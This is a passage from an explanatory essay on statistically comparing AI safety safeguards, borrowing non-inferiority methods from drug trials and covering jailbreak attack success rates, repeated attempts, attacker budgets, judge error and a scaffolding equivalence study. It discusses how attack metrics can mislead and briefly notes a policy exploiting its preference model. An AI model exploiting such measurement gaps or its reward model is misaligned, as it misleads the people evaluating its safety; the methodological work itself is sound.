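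A margin that keeps 95 percent of the effect still allows the rate of successful attacks to rise from 5 to 7.5 percent, a 50 percent increase. If the developer had required the new technique to keep only half the effect, as in the reteplase case, the margin would have been 25 points, and a technique that let through 29 percent of harmful requests could have passed. The EMA warns that a large loss of effect is not necessarily acceptable just because the standard treatment has a large effect.

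Any margin can be checked against Fleming's argument that it is inconsistent to call a loss acceptable if people would celebrate a gain of the same size. For example, a laboratory that would announce a fall from 5 to 2.5 percent as progress should have trouble calling a rise from 5 to 7.5 percent negligible.

A margin of a fixed number of percentage points also means different things at different starting rates, as Gringras notes of the two-point margin in the scaffolding study. If the standard safeguard lets through 0.5 percent of attacks, a margin of 2.5 points would allow its replacement to let through 3 percent, six times as many. A margin set as a ratio avoids this problem. The FDA reports that ratios tend to be more stable than differences when the underlying event rate varies between trials.

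### Passing the test while measurably worse

The last row of the table matches an example in the FDA guidance. In that example, M1 is 2, the new drug appears worse by 1, and the whole confidence interval lies between 0 and 2. The new drug has kept some of the old one's effect, so it meets the non-inferiority standard. But the interval excludes zero, so the trial also shows that the new drug is worse.

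A large trial is more likely to show that a treatment is worse than the standard one but within the allowed margin, because more data narrows the confidence interval. Fleming describes a planned trial of the painkiller celecoxib, designed to rule out a 33 percent increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths compared with naproxen. If the researchers had continued until 1,000 patients had such an event, instead of the planned 508, they could have ruled out that increase and still found that celecoxib was more dangerous.

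Fleming concludes that non-inferiority shows only that a treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard, not that it is "at least as good." AI developers can run thousands of trials cheaply, so they will probably often find that a new technique is measurably worse but still non-inferior. A developer with the result in the last row should report that the new technique lets through between 0.9 and 2.1 points more attacks and explain why that is acceptable, because the word "non-inferior" on its own would mislead most readers.

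### When any technique would pass

A non-inferiority test is only informative if it has assay sensitivity, the ability to show a difference between techniques if there is one. Suppose the attacks in the worked example are so weak that only 1 percent succeed against the unprotected model and 0.5 percent against the standard technique. If a new technique does nothing, 1 percent of attacks will succeed against it too. With 1,000 trials per arm, the upper bound on its loss is about 1.3 points, so it passes easily.

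The FDA warns that well-designed trials of drugs for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If two such drugs perform equally well in a trial, both may have worked or neither may have. A superiority trial doesn't have this problem, because finding a difference shows that the trial could detect one.

Carelessness also makes a "no worse than" test easier to pass. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial where the treatments get mixed up so badly that half the patients in each group receive the new drug and half the old one. The groups will look alike, so the new drug will probably pass. An AI developer would get the same result if a configuration error left the old filter running in both arms of the test.

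A poor grader can also let a worse technique pass. If the true rates of harmful replies are 5 percent for the standard technique and 9 percent for the new one, the loss is 4 points and the new technique should fail. But if the grader recognises only half of them, the measured rates are 2.5 and 4.5 percent. The apparent loss is then 2 points, and the new technique will pass a large enough test.

Drug researchers usually have no placebo group in a non-inferiority trial, so they also have to assume that the standard treatment works as well now as it did in the past. This is called the constancy assumption. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin. If many patients in a new trial carry bacteria that have become resistant to it, a new antibiotic may appear as effective as vancomycin when both are useless.

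Constancy is an unreliable assumption for AI safeguards, because attackers can adapt within days. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the standard filter, matching that filter is no longer much evidence that a new technique works. The underlying models change as well. Suppose a newer model refuses most harmful requests on its own, so that 20 percent succeed without a filter and 5 percent succeed with the standard one. The filter's effect has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 15, so a margin of 2.5 points now preserves about 83 percent of it instead of 95 percent. The developer has to measure the effect again for each new model and each new set of attacks.

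### Testing without a safeguard

The best remedy is to measure the standard technique's effect within the same experiment. The EMA describes a three-arm trial, which randomly assigns patients to the new treatment, the standard one or a placebo. Comparing the standard treatment with the placebo shows directly whether the trial could detect an effect. The researchers can then check whether the new treatment beats the placebo and compare it with the standard one.

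The EMA considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients go without a treatment that is known to work. It accepts the design mainly for conditions that are temporary or worsen slowly, where a limited time on placebo does no lasting harm. The agency's page for this guideline, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, listed the consultation as closed in August 2026, but no final version had appeared. Until one does, the EMA's guidance from 2000 and 2005 remains in place.

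In a laboratory test of an AI model, the ethical obstacle largely disappears, because no patient goes untreated when an unprotected model answers a test prompt on a closed system. The third arm also needs few trials. In the worked example, 200 trials on the unprotected model would be enough to show that the standard technique's effect was between about 48 and 62 points.

Testing an unprotected model still poses practical and ethical problems. The model may produce dangerous instructions that the developer has to keep secure and that some graders should not see. Outside evaluators often can't get access to a model without safeguards. If the technique is a training method, the third arm requires a comparable model trained without it, which may be expensive. The original objection also fully applies if a company wants to run the experiment on real users, because removing a safeguard from live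 traffic could expose people to harm. Even so, a laboratory comparison that leaves out the unprotected model needs a good explanation.

An experiment can also include deliberately weakened safeguards, to check that it detects a loss of the size that matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that Kaplan devised earlier that year to test whether faster ways of running a model lower its output quality. Kaplan included changes with a known effect, which the test should detect, and compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. A safeguard comparison that passes both checks has much better evidence of assay sensitivity than one that relies on past results.

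### Creep over successive replacements

Small permitted losses can add up. If four successive replacements each lose the full 2.5-point margin to the one before, the rate of successful attacks rises from 5 percent to 7.5, 10, 12.5 and then 15 percent. Each replacement is within the margin, but the last lets through three times as many attacks as the original technique. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and Schumi and Wittes mention "technocreep" as the equivalent for medical devices, some of which regulators clear because they resemble older ones.

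A properly run test would rarely approve four replacements as bad as these, since each has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Slightly smaller losses pass much more often. With 10,000 trials per arm, a technique that is 1.5 points worse than a standard with a 5 percent rate passes about 86 percent of the time. Four such replacements raise the rate from 5 to 11 percent, and each is more likely to pass than to fail. Repeated attempts also make a wrong approval more likely. A developer who independently tests 28 variants, all worse by exactly the margin, has about an even chance of getting at least one approved.

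Fleming shows how creep could have happened with antifungal drugs. The first drug won approval in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A second drug matched it, and both succeeded in 49 percent of patients. A third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7 percent of patients, compared with 30.1 percent for the second drug. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from a loss of 12 points to a loss of 0.1. The trials defined success differently, which explains part of the fall from 49 percent. An advisory committee judged the evidence for voriconazole inadequate, but the drug would have passed with a margin of 15 points, and a fourth drug could then have been tested against it as the standard.

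Software makes creep more likely because developers can change it quickly. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating a diagnostic model. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. To be approved, an update had to be no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

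In one simulation, a company proposed updates that each made either sensitivity or specificity 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. When the policy compared each update only with the most recently approved version, both measures fell from about 79 percent to about 72 percent over 200 rounds, even though the policy required an improvement on one of them.

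One fix is to compare every update with the original model. This worked well in the first simulation but not in a second one, where the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The original model's sensitivity and specificity were about 70 percent, so later versions could lose most of what the company had gained and still pass. This policy ended at about 75 percent on both measures, compared with about 80 percent for policies that kept up with the improvements.

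Feng and colleagues propose that each update be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. Their policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a moving time window, so each new test uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. A second policy lets the company recover some of the allowance by showing that a new model is clearly superior to the current benchmark. In the simulation that produced creep, both policies kept sensitivity and specificity at about 78 percent.

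These protections somewhat delay good updates, and they depend on stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, bad updates sometimes looked better than the current version, and the first policy approved some of them. It ended with sensitivity and specificity of about 63 percent, whereas keeping the original model would have given 77 percent. Conditions may well be unstable for AI safeguards too, because attackers change their methods. Feng and colleagues also say that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates, and they suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years.

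AI developers have an advantage here because they can archive the original safeguard and rerun it, alongside the unprotected model, in every later comparison. Rerunning it is easy for a separate filter but harder for a training method, because the developer would have to retrain the current model with the old method. Developers can also set one total margin for the whole series of replacements, so that four successive changes share 2.5 points.

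### Shared prompts and related prompts

The worked example used separate prompts for each technique. A developer can usually get a more precise answer by giving both techniques the same prompts, because some prompts are harder to resist than others and a shared set removes much of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then finding the standard error of those differences:

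SE_paired = √(SE_new² + SE_std² − 2 × r × SE_new × SE_std)

Here SE_new and SE_std are the standard errors of the two rates, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The standard error of the difference gets smaller as the prompts that are difficult for one technique overlap more with those that are difficult for the other.

Suppose we test both techniques in the example on the same 1,000 prompts. The new one fails on 55 and the standard one on 50, and both fail on 30 of the same prompts. The upper bound on the loss falls from 2.45 points to about 1.8. With only 500 prompts and the same proportions, it is about 2.4, so the comparison that failed earlier now passes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models, which would suit an experiment that also includes the unprotected model.

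Pairing is harder when a human red team adapts its attacks to each safeguard, because the two techniques are then tested on different prompts. The developer can still use the same list of harmful goals for both techniques and randomise which one each attacker tries first.

Related prompts cause the opposite problem. Red teams often make many versions of one attack by rewording or translating it, and if one version works, the others probably will too. Treating the versions as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Miller measured this effect on three public tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error that accounts for the grouping was three times as large as the one that assumes independence. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

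This would overturn the result in the worked example. If the 1,000 attacks in each arm consist of 100 basic attacks in ten versions each, and scores within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3, the upper bound on the loss rises from 2.45 points to about 4.3. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for two models scored on the same grouped data. Resampling whole groups at random is another way to estimate the uncertainty, though *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that this works poorly with very few groups.

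Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Correcting an error of that size would raise the bound in the worked example to between 3.8 and 5.4 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends building explicit statistical models of benchmark results, partly to show how much of the variation comes from each source.

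A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and labelled the prompt safe or unsafe by the majority of its replies. A single run matched that label 92.5 percent of the time, and three runs raised the figure to 95 percent.

Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they don't replace new prompts. In an example by Miller, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against making the model's output less random just to get a steadier score, since that changes the behaviour being tested. For safety, the average rate of harmful replies is more useful than a label decided by majority vote. A model that gives a harmful reply to a prompt in 15 percent of runs would be labelled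 safe, but someone who asks ten times has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

### When neither technique fails

Some harms are so rare that neither technique may fail during a test. If a technique fails in none of n independent trials, the upper 95 percent bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which n trials would still produce no failures 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. The stricter 97.5 percent bound, which matches the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval, is about 3.7/n.

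Seeing no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, rules out only failure rates above about 0.57 percent. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The same limit applies to comparisons. If neither technique fails in testing, the new technique's failure rate could still exceed the standard one's by as much as the new technique's upper bound, because the standard technique's true rate might be zero.

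Larger tests help only up to a point. Kaur considers a test limited to 100,000 prompts, which is far larger than current benchmarks. Even a clean result, with no harmful responses, couldn't halve the odds that a model has a certain rate of harm rather than half that rate if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A procedure that is better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones would help more than extra prompts. The better of Kaur's two imaginary red-teaming procedures rarely succeeds against safe models. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts give for a harm that occurs once in 1,000.

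The rule also needs a clear count of independent trials, which published results often lack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks the model had attempted 30 times each, and the tests in Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. None of these numbers can simply replace n in the formula. A reported rate of "0%" without a count is even less useful, because it may be a small number rounded down.

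A developer can make the test easier by choosing a more common endpoint, such as partly harmful replies instead of complete weapon instructions. But the developer then has to know how a loss on the common endpoint translates into a loss on the one that matters. Fleming says medicine rarely has enough evidence to work this out.

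## When two safety scores can be compared

A non-inferiority test compares two numbers and assumes that both measure the same thing. Suppose one hospital reports how many patients survive for two years after a new treatment, and another reports how many survive for three years after the standard one. Doctors couldn't determine from these results which treatment is better, even with more patients or a narrower confidence interval. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem.

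We can treat each safety score as an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity someone wants to know. For a safeguard, this might be the probability that a harmful request of the kind attackers actually make will succeed against the deployed system. Two scores can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim someone wants to make. Comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate fails this condition, even if both rates are accurate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each score measures its own estimand well.

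Chouldechova and colleagues write about comparing models and methods of attack, but the same conditions apply when a developer compares two safeguards. They don't apply to every use of red-teaming. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so if a new technique reveals a serious fault that the standard one missed, the finding matters even without a success rate.

### What goes into an attack success rate

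To say what a rate estimates, researchers need a threat model and a rule for combining the results of several attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues divide the threat model into success criteria, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions.

The success criteria define which replies count as harmful. Ideally, an expert would decide whether each reply breaks a written policy. In practice, a program called a judge, often another language model, classifies the replies. If one study counts every reply that isn't a refusal and another counts only replies that would help a criminal, their rates will differ even if both judges apply their criteria perfectly.

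The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. Researchers approximate it with a list of prompts, which may match it poorly. One large study of attacks used 160 supposedly harmful questions, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31 to 52 percent of the questions succeeded without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against the OpenAI policy those questions were meant to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one question, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. A safeguard that blocked all ten would score better than one that applied the policy correctly.

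Lists of prompts also make it hard to compare a model's safety across hazards. If a model answers more questions about adult content than about crime, the adult content questions may just be milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of questions come from real users' requests.

The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, and how the model is set up. They include how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker developed the attack on the same model and requests, and how randomly the model chooses its words. Two studies can use identical prompts and still differ on all of these.

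### One attempt or a hundred

The rule for combining attempts, called aggregation, can change a score more than the safeguard does. The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but many studies report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

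1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, and about a 63 percent chance in 100 tries. A researcher could therefore report either 1 percent or 63 percent for the same attack on the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a well-known study that reported success rates of 89 percent for a new attack and 31 percent for an established one. The researchers had generated 392 replies to each request with the new attack and used a scoring program to select the most promising, but they generated only one reply per request with the established attack. With 392 tries, even an attack that has a 1 percent chance of working each time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the two rates don't show which attack is more effective.

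Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by giving 100 harmful requests to two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They collected 49 replies to each request at each of the original study's 49 settings, which vary how randomly a model chooses its words. For the larger model, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

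The average for single replies did not show a change in how success was spread across requests. At more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A small chance hardly affects the average, but it makes success much more likely over 49 tries.

Repeated attempts could also reverse a comparison of two safeguards. Suppose the standard safeguard always fails on 5 requests out of 100 and never on the other 95, while the new one has a 3 percent chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. With one attempt per request, the failure rates are 5 percent and 3 percent, so the new safeguard looks better. With 100 attempts per request, the standard safeguard still fails on 5 percent of requests, but the new one fails at least once on about 95 percent. If the real threat is someone who keeps trying, a larger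 sample of single attempts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong safeguard.

Which way of counting is better depends on the harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs to succeed only once, so the chance of at least one success is the better estimand. The harm from sycophancy comes from ordinary conversations, so the average rate is more useful. The developer has to use the same estimand for both techniques.

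Repeating questions without an attack also provides a baseline, which researchers often leave out. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the smaller Llama 2 model each of the 160 questions from the large study 50 times, without any attack and with the randomness of its replies set very high. At least one reply succeeded for 83 percent of the questions. The best of the 17 attacks in the large study had reached 88 percent on that model, and most of the others were below 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that some elaborate attacks may do little better than repeating the question.

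In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at the default setting of a popular program for running models. They asked a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each and without any attack. All three of their judges recorded no successes with one try per request, but success rates of 100, 80 and 50 percent with 100 tries. The highest figure came from a judge that only looked for typical phrases of refusal, and some of the replies it counted as successes were incoherent. One researcher's informal reading of the replies gave about 42 percent. Repetition therefore exposes real failures, but it also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

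### Equal effort for the attacker

If an attacker works harder against one of two safeguards, that safeguard will look worse, even if both are tested with the same requests and the same judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a study of attacks carried out over several messages, concludes that for some methods the success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

The amount of effort can also change how the options rank. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 attacks while limiting how many times each could query the target model. On one small Llama model, with five queries per request, one attack succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests and another on 43.5 percent. With 100 queries, the first succeeded on 91.5 percent and the second on 96.0 percent. A study that reported results at only one of these limits would have given a misleading ranking.

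In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 after they changed the limits. They changed both the number of replies and the way one attack searched for a successful prompt, so we can't attribute the reversal to the number of replies alone. They also didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much effort each success took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that an attack that works on the first query counts the same as one that uses up the whole budget. This matters for safeguards because they are often meant partly to slow attackers down. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, the risk estimate depends on how long an attack takes.

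*TRACE* (2026) accounts for attackers' effort by dividing the average effort per request by the success rate, which gives the effort per success, and then dividing that by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose attackers use an average of 5 queries per request on an undefended model and succeed half the time, so they need 10 queries per success. Two safeguards both cut the success rate to 10 percent, so they look equal on success rate alone, but attackers use an average of 20 queries per request against one and 100 against the other. They therefore need 200 queries per success against the first and 1,000 against the second, which is 20 and 100 times as many as against the undefended model.

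However, effort is hard to reduce to one number. He and colleagues count queries to the target model because every attack needs them, outsiders can observe them, and companies limit them or suspend accounts that send too many suspicious ones. They count calls to the attacker's own helper model separately. No attack that used a helper model needed both the fewest queries and the fewest helper calls at every level of success. For human red teams, effort also includes skill and experience. A team that has spent a year attacking the standard safeguard knows its weak points, so giving the team one week with each safeguard would favour the new one.

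Safeguards that look strong against a fixed set of attacks can fail against attackers who adapt to them. Comparing two safeguards under the same attack budget is therefore more informative if attackers can tailor their attacks to each one.

### A judge that favours one technique

Even when the estimands match, a judge's mistakes can create a difference between two techniques or hide one. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic for a single attempt. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

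measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly counts as harmful. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to compare two models' scores, because the same accuracy can come from different TPRs and FPRs. In the paper's example, half of each model's replies are harmful, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each model's replies. Yet the measured rates are 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 76 and 16 percent for the first model, and 90 and 30 percent for the second.

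False positives distort measured failure rates more when real harm is rare, because there are more acceptable replies to misjudge. Suppose the standard technique has a true failure rate of 5 percent and the new one 8 percent, and the judge recognises 90 percent of harmful replies from both. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of the standard technique's acceptable replies but only 1 percent of the new one's, the measured rates are about 8.3 and 8.1 percent. The new technique appears slightly better when it is actually 3 points worse, and it could easily pass a test that allows it to be at most 2.5 points worse.

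A new training method could well cause such a gap, because it may change the style of a model's refusals as well as their number. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64 and 36 percent.

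Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement when they tested eight attacks on three small models. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0 percent when scored by the judge that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7 percent by a trained classifier, and 2.7 percent by a language model with detailed scoring instructions. For one of the three models, they read the 50 replies selected for scoring and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing it or helping with it.

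No single correction would have made these judges agree. For a different attack, the classifier recorded no successes, while the language model recorded a success rate of 37.3 percent. Researchers usually use human labels to find out which judge is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 replies that people had labelled, and found that the judges substantially overestimated how often attacks succeed. It explains that attacks often produce distorted text unlike the harmful replies that judges have learned to recognise.

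Simple scoring programs make mistakes too. Gringras describes a test of commercial software for AI agents in which two products appeared to differ by 48 points on factual questions. The scoring program searched for a capital letter as the answer, so when a reply began with words like "I can determine", it recorded "I" as the chosen option. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the replies, after running the analysis in many different ways had failed to reveal it.

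### Equivalent on average

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, the study where this error turned up, is one of the most careful equivalence tests in AI safety so far. It shows how much an average can hide even when the researcher chooses the margin in advance. Gringras gave 2,617 questions to six leading models, both directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold lets a model work in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate copies answer them, and combines the results.

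The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored replies. The largest exclusion was 2,000 replies that the wrong version of Google's Gemini gave to the sycophancy questions, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

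The models gave safe answers 75.9 percent of the time when asked directly. The multi-agent scaffold lowered this to 75.0 percent. Both it and ReAct passed the equivalence test with the two-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6 percent, a loss of 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The results for each benchmark are less reassuring. The table shows the change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with direct questioning.

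| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.21, equivalent | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28, equivalent | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.63, equivalent | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.24 | −0.48, equivalent | +6.68 |

Only four of the twelve comparisons met the two-point margin. The multi-agent scaffold passed on average because gains on two benchmarks offset a large loss on bias. The average does not justify that trade, because fewer misconceptions do not help someone harmed by biased answers.

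The loss on bias is hard to interpret because BBQ includes both questions that the accompanying passage answers and questions that it leaves open. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent, while accuracy on the open ones, where the right answer is "unknown", rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. The critic may have made the models too reluctant to name anyone, and a single bias score does not separate that fault from prejudice.

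Averages across models can also hide large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the overall rate of resisting sycophancy by less than half a point. But the rate fell by 16.8 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4.

Map-reduce also raises a problem of conceptual coherence. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split them up, so the copies working on the parts were effectively answering a different question. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions, four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The scaffold still lowers scores on these benchmarks, but much of the drop doesn't show that the models' values or habits changed.

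Gringras then tested the effect of format directly on five models, using 220 matched questions. The gap on sycophancy was the 19.6 points mentioned earlier. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher than multiple-choice ones on bias and 5.7 points higher on misconceptions, but open-ended answers scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. So changing the format, and the scoring method with it, moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points, several times the margin.

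The format changed which model looked best. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1 to 42.1 percent), but less often in open-ended form (60.0 to 75.0 percent). A developer could therefore favour either model just by choosing the format.

### Why one overall score is not enough

It would be convenient to combine all these results into one safety score per model. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be, using a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. The idea is that a good exam should rank students in much the same order if the examiners replace its questions with others of the same kind. Here the models are the students, and the question is whether their ranking would survive a different choice of scaffolds and benchmarks. In simplified form, the coefficient is:

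G = V_model / (V_model + V_choice)

V_model is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. V_choice is the variance that arises because different models do well with different benchmarks and scaffolds. A value of 1 would mean that the choice of tests doesn't affect the ranking, and 0 would mean that the score doesn't reflect any lasting difference in safety between models.

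The estimate was 0.251, which means that the choice of tests contributed about three times as much variance as lasting differences between the models. But the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good), largely because the calculation uses only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before the exclusions lowered it to zero. The study therefore shows that this overall safety score can't justify a decision to release a model, but it doesn't prove that such a score is unreliable.

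More tests would help, but perhaps not enough. Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, instead of four of each, would raise the coefficient to about 0.51. The coefficient describes how well a score ranks different models, while someone replacing a safeguard may be comparing two versions of the same model. That comparison could be more stable, but the opposite effects on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 are a reason to check.

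The study has other limits. Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without that model's results, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, and the small differences for the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. The benchmarks also cover fairly mild harms, so nobody knows whether scores on deception or helping with weapons depend as much on the format.

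### Designing a fair comparison

A developer who wants to replace a safeguard should test both techniques on the same items, in the same format and with the same model settings. But if the developer used those items to train or adjust the new technique, its score will be too good, so the developer should test both on fresh items. More generally, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, researchers need one definition but different tests.

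The same judge should score both techniques, and people should check a sample of its decisions for each technique separately. If the error rates differ, the formula above can be turned round to estimate the true rates:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives the correct 50 percent for both models in the paper's example. The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates, and it becomes unstable when a poor judge's TPR is close to its FPR. It also helps if the judge can't tell which technique it is scoring. Gringras removed traces of the scaffolds and the models' names from replies before the judge saw them. Hiding the technique is harder when a new training method gives replies a recognisable style.

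A curve shows the effect of attacker effort better than a single figure. If the developer reports the attack's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, readers can see whether the new technique is worse only against persistent attackers. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing plain requests with the same number of attempts, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition. This requires the developer to record every attempt and reply. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers can rarely repair a faulty comparison afterwards, because few keep detailed enough records.

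The developer should report results separately for each model and each hazard, and the new technique should normally have to pass on all of them. This makes the test much harder to pass. If a technique that is good enough has an independent 90 percent chance of passing on each of four hazards, it will pass on all four only about 66 percent of the time. The developer can improve those odds by collecting more data. Averaging the hazards would also improve them, but it would let the multi-agent scaffold pass despite its loss on bias.

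The margin and any other choices that could change the verdict have to be fixed in advance. Gringras listed 29 such choices before collecting data, including how to treat unreadable answers and which statistical model to use. In the main check, he varied three choices in 18 combinations. The map-reduce loss was statistically significant in all 18, while the small difference for ReAct was significant in 12.

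Choosing an endpoint in advance doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, but later discovered that they tested factual knowledge about AI, so a scaffold could have passed without being tested for sycophancy. He added a new set, kept the old one as a control, and reported the change.

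## Experiments on constitutional training and human feedback

Constitutional training is the clearest case so far of a new safety technique replacing part of an accepted one. Two experiments, from 2022 and 2023, compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels. More recent work has mostly compared ways of teaching a model a written specification, and has tested whether what the model learns carries over to situations unlike those in training.

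### How judgements become a training signal

Both methods train a preference model on pairs of replies in which a labeller has picked the better one. If r is the preference model's score for a reply, training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is close to zero when the chosen reply scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the preference model scores the rejected reply higher.

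These scores then guide the assistant's reinforcement learning. A team at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, maximised this objective:

(1 − β) × score − β × drift

Drift measures how far the assistant's replies have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty for drift is controlled by β, which the team set at 0.05. Without the penalty, the assistant may learn to produce strange or low-quality text that the preference model happens to score highly.

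In constitutional training, a feedback model replaces the human labeller. The developer shows it the conversation, one principle from the constitution, and two replies marked A and B. The label comes from the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next word. If they are 60 and 40 percent, the label records a 60 percent preference for A. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they let the feedback model reason in writing first, its probabilities were all close to 0 or 100 percent, so they restricted them to between 40 and 60 percent. After the labelling, constitutional training follows the same steps as training on human feedback.

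AI labellers also make mistakes. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two replies, their largest labeller still picked the same position in 18 percent of pairs. Their smallest did so in 56 percent, so it was often responding to the order rather than the content. To reduce this effect, Lee and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

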